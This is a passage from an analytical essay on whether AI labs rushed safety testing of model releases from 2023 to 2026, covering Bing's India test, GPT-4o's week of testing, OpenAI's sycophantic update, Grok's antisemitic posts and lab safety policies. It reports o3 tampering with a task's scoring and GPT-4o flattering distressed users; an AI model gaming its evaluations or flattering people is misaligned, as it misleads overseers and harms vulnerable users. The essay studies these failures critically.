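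Of the four tests, Bing scores highest on the third, because a long test conversation or a search of the forum would probably have revealed the fault. Harm did follow, though it was mostly upsetting messages. The case is better evidence of overconfidence than of haste. There is little evidence that Microsoft committed to a date too early or skipped a step before the February launch, but Parakhin was much more confident that nobody had complained than his team's search for complaints justified.

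### The test in India

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's preview had been running on it for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. Members of the public had been using an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Some had used one before the Bing preview, without the approval that the two companies' own rules required.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in 2023 as a body that reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. The companies had established its processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

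In June 2024, the New York Times reported Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard from others that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

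Microsoft's account changed as follows:

- In February 2023, a spokesperson said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.
- In June 2024, another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied Kokotajlo's claims. He said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The NZ Herald still carries this version of the article.
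- After the article appeared, Shaw reversed the denial. "After more research", he said, Microsoft had found that Bing ran a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also described the episode in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

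This is the clearest case of a skipped step in the period, because the company admitted skipping it. It is doubtful that the step would have mattered, since the board approved the test afterwards, which suggests it would have done so beforehand too. It is also not known whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model. An older model is quite possible because the GPT-4 test was small.

Campbell's point about precedent is the stronger criticism. Approval after the fact gives reviewers little reason to refuse, because the system is already running and nothing terrible has happened. NASA's managers reasoned similarly about foam. The episode also raised doubts about what OpenAI's directors knew. Altman did not tell them about the test, according to a report that Windows Central summarised, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the report's allegations. Tasha McCauley, a former director,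 testified at the 2026 trial to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the company's commercial arm, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

### GPT-4o's single week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

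The main account is a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that leaders had planned the party before they knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

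A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had realised by April that time would be short. He raised this with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

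He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, and "I definitely don't think we skirted on" them. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Afterwards the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had carried out extensive internal and external tests. She acknowledged that the launch had put staff under stress, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

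Neither side disputes the single week or the stress, and nobody in the Post's account identifies a planned test that the team left out. They disagree about whether finishing every test amounts to a proper review. Understanding a test's result takes time beyond running it, and an odd result is hard to investigate a few days before launch. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group implies that the team had too little time for this work.

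OpenAI's fallback plan deserves more credit than it usually gets. Reviewers find it hard to object to a model when rejecting it means having no launch. Because OpenAI had a tested version ready, it could have rejected the newer model and still launched on schedule, which made it easier to act on a bad result. But the plan covered only results alarming enough for reviewers to notice within a week.

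The party is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Companies often plan celebrations before the work ends, and many of the employees who complained also expected GPT-4o to pass. That may have been reasonable, since an earlier version had already been tested. They were dismayed because leaders treated the new framework as an afterthought.

GPT-4o clearly passes the first two tests. Leaders set the date before the review ended, and reviewers lost time because of it, as OpenAI's own representative conceded. The third test is much harder to satisfy, because the framework's evaluations looked for catastrophic dangers and no such disaster followed. OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats the resulting delay to the voice feature as a sign of rushing, whereas Held offered the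 same decision as evidence of care. The decision fits both readings, because OpenAI announced the product before it was ready but did not release the part it was still testing.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They also allege that OpenAI moved up the model's launch to beat a Google announcement and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Other families have since made similar claims. The Post had already reported the one-week figure, so its appearance in a complaint does not corroborate it. The claims about Google and months of planned testing go beyond the Post's reporting and would need support from OpenAI's internal records.

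By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco Superior Court, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service, and that question was still unresolved.

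The answer affects how much the week of testing matters in court. Under strict liability, the families have to show that the product was defective, so hurried testing is largely irrelevant. Under negligence, they have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which makes the testing schedule central. If OpenAI wins the argument about products and services, its conduct in May 2024 may therefore receive closer attention.

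*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026. The complaints share counsel and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

Even if every allegation about the schedule is true, the link to these deaths is uncertain. Longer testing for biological weapons and hacking would not have shown how the model responds to a distressed teenager over several months. That would have taken a different test, and the families would need to show that OpenAI would have run it given more time. OpenAI also kept changing its models after launch, and withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery. Some of the deaths also came much later. The Lebanese boy in the most recent case died in April 2026, almost two years after the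 week in question.

### What former staff could know

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the same month, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote in a series of public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

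Leike's statement is strong evidence of how the company's leaders set priorities, because he headed a safety team and spoke under his own name. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, since he described a general pattern and did not identify any test that had been shortened. His team, Superalignment, was also separate from the preparedness team that ran the evaluations.

In a podcast interview, William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" and done "in service of meeting the shipping date". He resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, and Kokotajlo left in April, so neither can have seen the compressed week. Their accounts suggest that the pressure existed before GPT-4o. The evidence about the week itself comes from the Post's anonymous sources and from OpenAI.

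In June 2024, Saunders, Kokotajlo and other current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. Leike and Sutskever did not sign. The signatories warned of dangers up to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevented staff from criticising them over risks, to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Campaigners later sought legal protection for whistleblowers on similar grounds.

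The letter explains why accounts of particular launches were scarce, though it doesn't describe one itself. OpenAI's standard exit paperwork barred departing employees from criticising the company and threatened them with the loss of equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $1.7 million at risk, most of what he owned. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would drop the clause. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees.

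Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the whistleblowers had given the New York Times only one specific complaint, about the test in India, and that Microsoft denied it. This was fair until Microsoft withdrew its denial. Kokotajlo never claimed to have seen the test himself, but his second-hand account was more accurate on the main point than Microsoft's first official statement.

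## Shorter tests and two product post-mortems, 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, a complaint the company had already faced over GPT-4o. Eight people gave this account and said the work would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The complaint concerned o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, and the newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

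Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only after two months of review, according to a participant cited by Windows Central, so a one-week review would have ended too early to find them.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a lab in a hurry has good reason to automate, and automation can shorten a review without weakening it.

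### Faster tests or fewer tests

OpenAI had a technical reason to want quicker tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company published four days after the newspaper's article, attributes the faster pace to advances in reasoning that sometimes improve a model without a major new training run.

Automated tests are good at finding faults that occur fairly often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that o3 cheated on about 1% of its task attempts, according to OpenAI's system card. In one task that scored the speed of its code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. If a model cheats 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A computer can run them overnight, but somebody still has to recognise the cheating.

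Other work is harder to speed up. If automation had eliminated four-fifths of GPT-4's 26 weeks of testing, the rest would still have taken more than five weeks. Efficiency alone could explain a review of a few days only if automation had replaced nearly all the slow work, including whatever revealed GPT-4's dangerous abilities after two months.

However, the comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI. The six months covered the company's whole effort, while "days" describes the time some testers had with o3. By then OpenAI already had tests from earlier reasoning models, and in February it had released a research tool built on an early version of o3.

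METR's evaluation took 15 days, longer than the newspaper's sources described, but METR tested earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through development. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and a final set on the versions it meant to launch. Testing a checkpoint is a reasonable way to save time if the model changes little afterwards. If it does change, the slower tests cover a different model from the one customers receive.

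OpenAI could settle most of this. The most useful evidence would come from running its automated tests on the original GPT-4. If the tests found within days what people had taken two months to find, the efficiency argument would be largely right. A list of tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 but not on o3 would show whether it had dropped anything. Testers' requests for more time, and the replies, would show whether the review ended because the work was complete or because the launch date had arrived.

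More information can partly make up for a shorter test. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though it expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved. OpenAI also gave outside teams early checkpoints of GPT-5.

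The evidence that OpenAI shortened some tests of o3 is fairly good, because eight people described the change and the company defended its shorter schedule instead of denying it. But these accounts include no example of a dangerous ability in o3 that a longer review would have found.

### Missing reports and missing tests

In the same months, three companies released models without publishing a full safety report at launch.

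| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | Short model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | Model card on August 20 | xAI had run internal evaluations |

At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading companies, including Google and OpenAI, had promised to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best existing models, according to Fortune (2025). xAI, which Elon Musk had just founded, was not among them.

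When a report is missing, the company may have skipped its tests, but it may also have finished them and either been slow to write them up or decided to keep the results private. A late report is still some evidence of schedule pressure, though weak, because a company with time to spare could have written it before the launch.

OpenAI's position on GPT-4.1 was defensible under its own rules. Its framework covers an incremental update only if capability increases unexpectedly sharply, and OpenAI considered GPT-4.1 less capable than o3, which had not reached the High threshold. The weakness of these rules is that OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier. In May it published basic safety scores for GPT-4.1 online, which showed that it had run some tests but not whether it had run them before the release.

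Less evidence was available about Grok 4. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that other labs at least did some safety assessment before release and documented it, and that xAI did not. Marks worked for a competitor and could not see xAI's internal tests, so he could be sure only that xAI had not published a safety assessment.

xAI's own policy is better evidence. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a risk management framework from February, the company wrote that it would choose benchmarks and set thresholds for malicious use in a future version. xAI (2025) published a framework with quantitative thresholds on August 20, six weeks after Grok 4 came out. Whatever tests the company ran before the launch, it had no published pass mark for malicious use that Grok 4 could have failed.

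### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework took effect just before the o3 launch. One clause lets the company relax its safeguards, but only if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

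The argument for the clause is that safeguards reduce risk less when a rival has already released a similar model without them. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance of severe harm each year. If nobody else has released such a model, OpenAI can remove most of that risk by adding safeguards to its own. If a rival has released one, people who want to cause harm can use it instead, and OpenAI's safeguards may lower the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point. The safeguards would still take time and money and block some legitimate requests.

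Critics saw the clause as an invitation to lower standards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI had promised to stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep that promise with very few of its own, and safety would depend almost entirely on the judgement about overall risk. Small increases in risk can also add up. If five labs each relax their safeguards because they consider an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk negligible, together they add 1.5 points.

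The timing is also awkward because OpenAI would be most likely to consider using the clause soon after a rival's launch, when the pressure to respond with its own is greatest.

Rivals can also affect ordinary safety reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make weaker safeguards look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause and making the public acknowledgement it requires.

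### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. ChatGPT also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

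OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. Willison (2025), who had found the first one "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI uses several reward signals, each scoring a different quality of an answer. For this update, it combined a number of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

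OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave these signals, but an invented example shows how changing them can reverse the result. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training reinforces flattery.

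OpenAI then put the model through its usual review. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

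Expert staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the check had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal finding. Even so, OpenAI would have had a clearer warning than it acknowledged in its post-mortem.

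The last step was an A/B test, in which small groups of users try different versions. People preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and four employees said that users were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and was now judging it partly on the same thing. If the model had learned to flatter people, the flattery would improve its results on a test that needed to detect it.

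OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' unease. It launched, and later called that "the wrong call".

The choice resembles one that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had warned about in March. OpenAI had just published an essay on safety that presented its staged release of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of outsized caution. Brundage, who had worked on that release, objected that the essay set up a burden of proof under which the company would keep shipping unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He was writing about advanced AI in general, before this update existed. But the expert testers were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers on the eve of the Challenger launch, because they had a concern they could not quantify.

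By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March update to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, including this one. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was available for less than a week, so most of these cases probably have little to do with it. They are more relevant to the decision to keep using the March version.

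In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a faulty personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise about qualitative evidence is the most important, because it would have made the testers' unease count for more in April.

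GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, flattered users less, and outside experts judged it safer. But in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users weren't connecting with the safer version. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

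Trust in the wrong measurements fits the April launch better than haste does. Neither OpenAI nor the employees described a deadline or a shortened test. More time on the same tests could have made matters worse, because a longer A/B test would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people enjoyed flattery, and more confidence in the launch. The company relied on its metrics more than their quality justified, which is overprecision.

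Haste may still have contributed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and HH came about a month after the previous update. Employees were already working on tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI might have waited for those tests if it had been in less of a hurry.

### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on Musk's social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it published antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length.

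*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed a different change, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to code that fed into Grok, which brought back an old set of instructions. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that these were separate from the instructions added over the weekend, though both sets encouraged Grok to cause offence.

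xAI ran experiments to find which lines of the old instructions had caused the trouble, and singled out three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI found, they led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

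The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI noticed the posts that morning, which means it left Grok running for about three hours or more while it investigated. Pausing the account at once would have done very little harm by comparison.

In the explanation Engadget quotes, xAI does not say whether anyone tested or approved the update beforehand. Two months earlier, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt for unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, and had promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The new check may have covered edits to the prompt but not changes to the code that assembled it, in which case xAI's fix was too narrow.

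A trial run would very probably have caught the July fault. Testers could have had the updated system answer a few hundred hostile posts and read the replies in an afternoon. It is much less clear whether the company skipped such a test because of a deadline. CBS News reported that Musk had promoted a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the posts and that xAI launched Grok 4 the day after them. In its explanation, xAI did not connect the faulty update to either event.

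A more likely cause is that xAI did not think a change to the surrounding code needed the same care as a new model. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in April, when it expected its GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI concluded in its post-mortem that there was no such thing as a small launch.

The episode did not delay Grok 4, which had its own faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up the views of Musk or xAI. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt to answer from independent analysis (Willison, 2025). Ordinary questions triggered both faults, so a few hours of conversation before the launch might have revealed them. Editing the prompt afterwards fixed only the faults users had already found, and by the end of the year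 Grok's image tool had caused a larger scandal.

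## Faster releases and looser promises, December 2025 to June 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released twelve new versions of their main models in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The table below shows when each company opened a model to the public or to developers in general. A release counts if it had a new name or number and the company presented it as an advance on its best earlier models. The count excludes smaller and cheaper models, specialized coding models, models for selected customers, and updates that kept an old name. Each gap is the time since the same company's previous entry and counts toward the year in which it ended.

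| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini 1.0 (Dec 6) | 210 days |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 11) | 123.5 days |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) | 92 days |
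| 2026, to April 30 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | 73 days |

The median gap between releases fell from about seven months to less than two and a half, but the first figure comes from only three gaps and the last from five. The 2026 figure is also probably too low, because it excludes a long gap that was still open at the end of April. Google released two models in each full year, so the increase in 2025 came entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which went from two each to five.

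Some of the choices about which releases to count were close. For example, Anthropic released a much improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the same name. Counting it would raise the 2024 median by half a day and leave the 2025 median unchanged.

A short gap between releases doesn't prove that the safety review was short, because a lab can test one model while it trains the next. A lab that reviewed one model at a time, taking six weeks for each, could keep up with a release every 73 days but not with the 29-day gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

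### When an update needs a full review

Many releases are small improvements, and repeating every test for each one would take time that evaluators could spend on riskier models. Until February 2026, Anthropic had an explicit rule for deciding which models needed comprehensive testing. Under its May 2025 policy, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such testing. A model qualified if its results in risky subjects had improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. It also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could order it.

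Under the rule, staff compared each model with the last one they had fully tested, not the last one released. Suppose each update raises effective compute 1.6-fold. No single update comes near the fourfold threshold, but the third brings the total increase to 4.1-fold and triggers the full tests. NASA's managers had no fixed baseline like this because they compared each scorched O-ring with the one before.

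But a measure of capability can miss a change in behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter people without making it much more capable, and a rule like Anthropic's could have allowed its release without further tests. A lab that skips the full review for small updates still needs to run some quick tests of behaviour on every update.

Frequent releases can also make slow studies less informative. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low. It had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. A lab in that position may complete all its planned tests and still not know how dangerous its newest model is.

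Anthropic's new policy separates its main risk assessment from the release calendar. The company publishes a report every three to six months on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. The schedule gives staff more time for the overall assessment, but customers may be using a new model months before the next full report.

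### OpenAI's code red

Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped industry rankings after its release in November 2025. On December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

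Later that week, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2. The company had planned it for later in December but was now aiming for December 9, according to Sun (2025). The passage quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* attributes the change to pressure from competitors but describes the model as ready for release. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

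Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told journalists that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. This is easy to believe about the model itself, since OpenAI could hardly have built it in ten days, but the code red may still have changed the release date.

The reports support the first of the four tests fairly well, because they describe a release date that moved for commercial reasons. They don't identify any safety test that OpenAI shortened or skipped. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025), some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release, but to develop the model further rather than to allow a longer safety review.

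Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January. A lab can therefore misjudge how much a delay would hurt its business, as well as how dangerous it is to go ahead. If it expects delays to cost $60 million each when they would cost $20 million, it will reject some that are worth making, even if it has judged the safety risk correctly.

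### What Anthropic stopped promising

In the 2025 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the model's files, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. The company expected to need the harshest of these steps only rarely.

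The first version of the commitment, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the exception in the second version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment with two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do, including the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it already had in place. The other contains more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which involve a model powerful enough to compress two years of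 AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

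Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. That freedom is useful if the company's leaders want to pause, but if they don't, an employee who thinks they should has no rule to cite.

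Anthropic's main reason for the change was that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose four labs each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from four points to three. Anthropic's argument needs something like the pause making each of the other three more than a third of a point riskier, which would raise the total above four. GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real, but notes that a pause would also be a credible signal of danger and might persuade governments to act. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger, because no leading lab has tried such a pause.

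Anthropic's further reasons were that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The company quoted a finding by the research organisation RAND that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Another argument for the change is that it encourages honesty about risk. According to GovAI, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that conclusion could force it to stop. A strict rule can therefore encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that a risk is high and carry on, so it has less reason to avoid an honest assessment. However, that assessment may not change what the company does.

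Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm lines accepts a little more danger each time. Vaughan described a similar process at NASA. GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

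Engadget also linked the timing to the Pentagon, which was then pressing Anthropic over how the military could use its models. The link is weak because Anthropic's explanation concerns rival developers, and the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

The policy itself is stronger evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic gives its rivals' behaviour as the reason for withdrawing the commitment. But it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it kept its existing safeguards. The change therefore made a future rushed release easier to justify, but was not itself a rushed release. To replace some of the pressure the commitment had put on it, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It had met two of the goals by April. Anthropic had also revised the policy four more times by July 8, so anyone checking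 its conduct needed to know which version applied at the time.

### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Many used it to remove clothing from photographs of women, and some from photographs of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers sexualised images of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many were edits of real people's photographs made without their consent.

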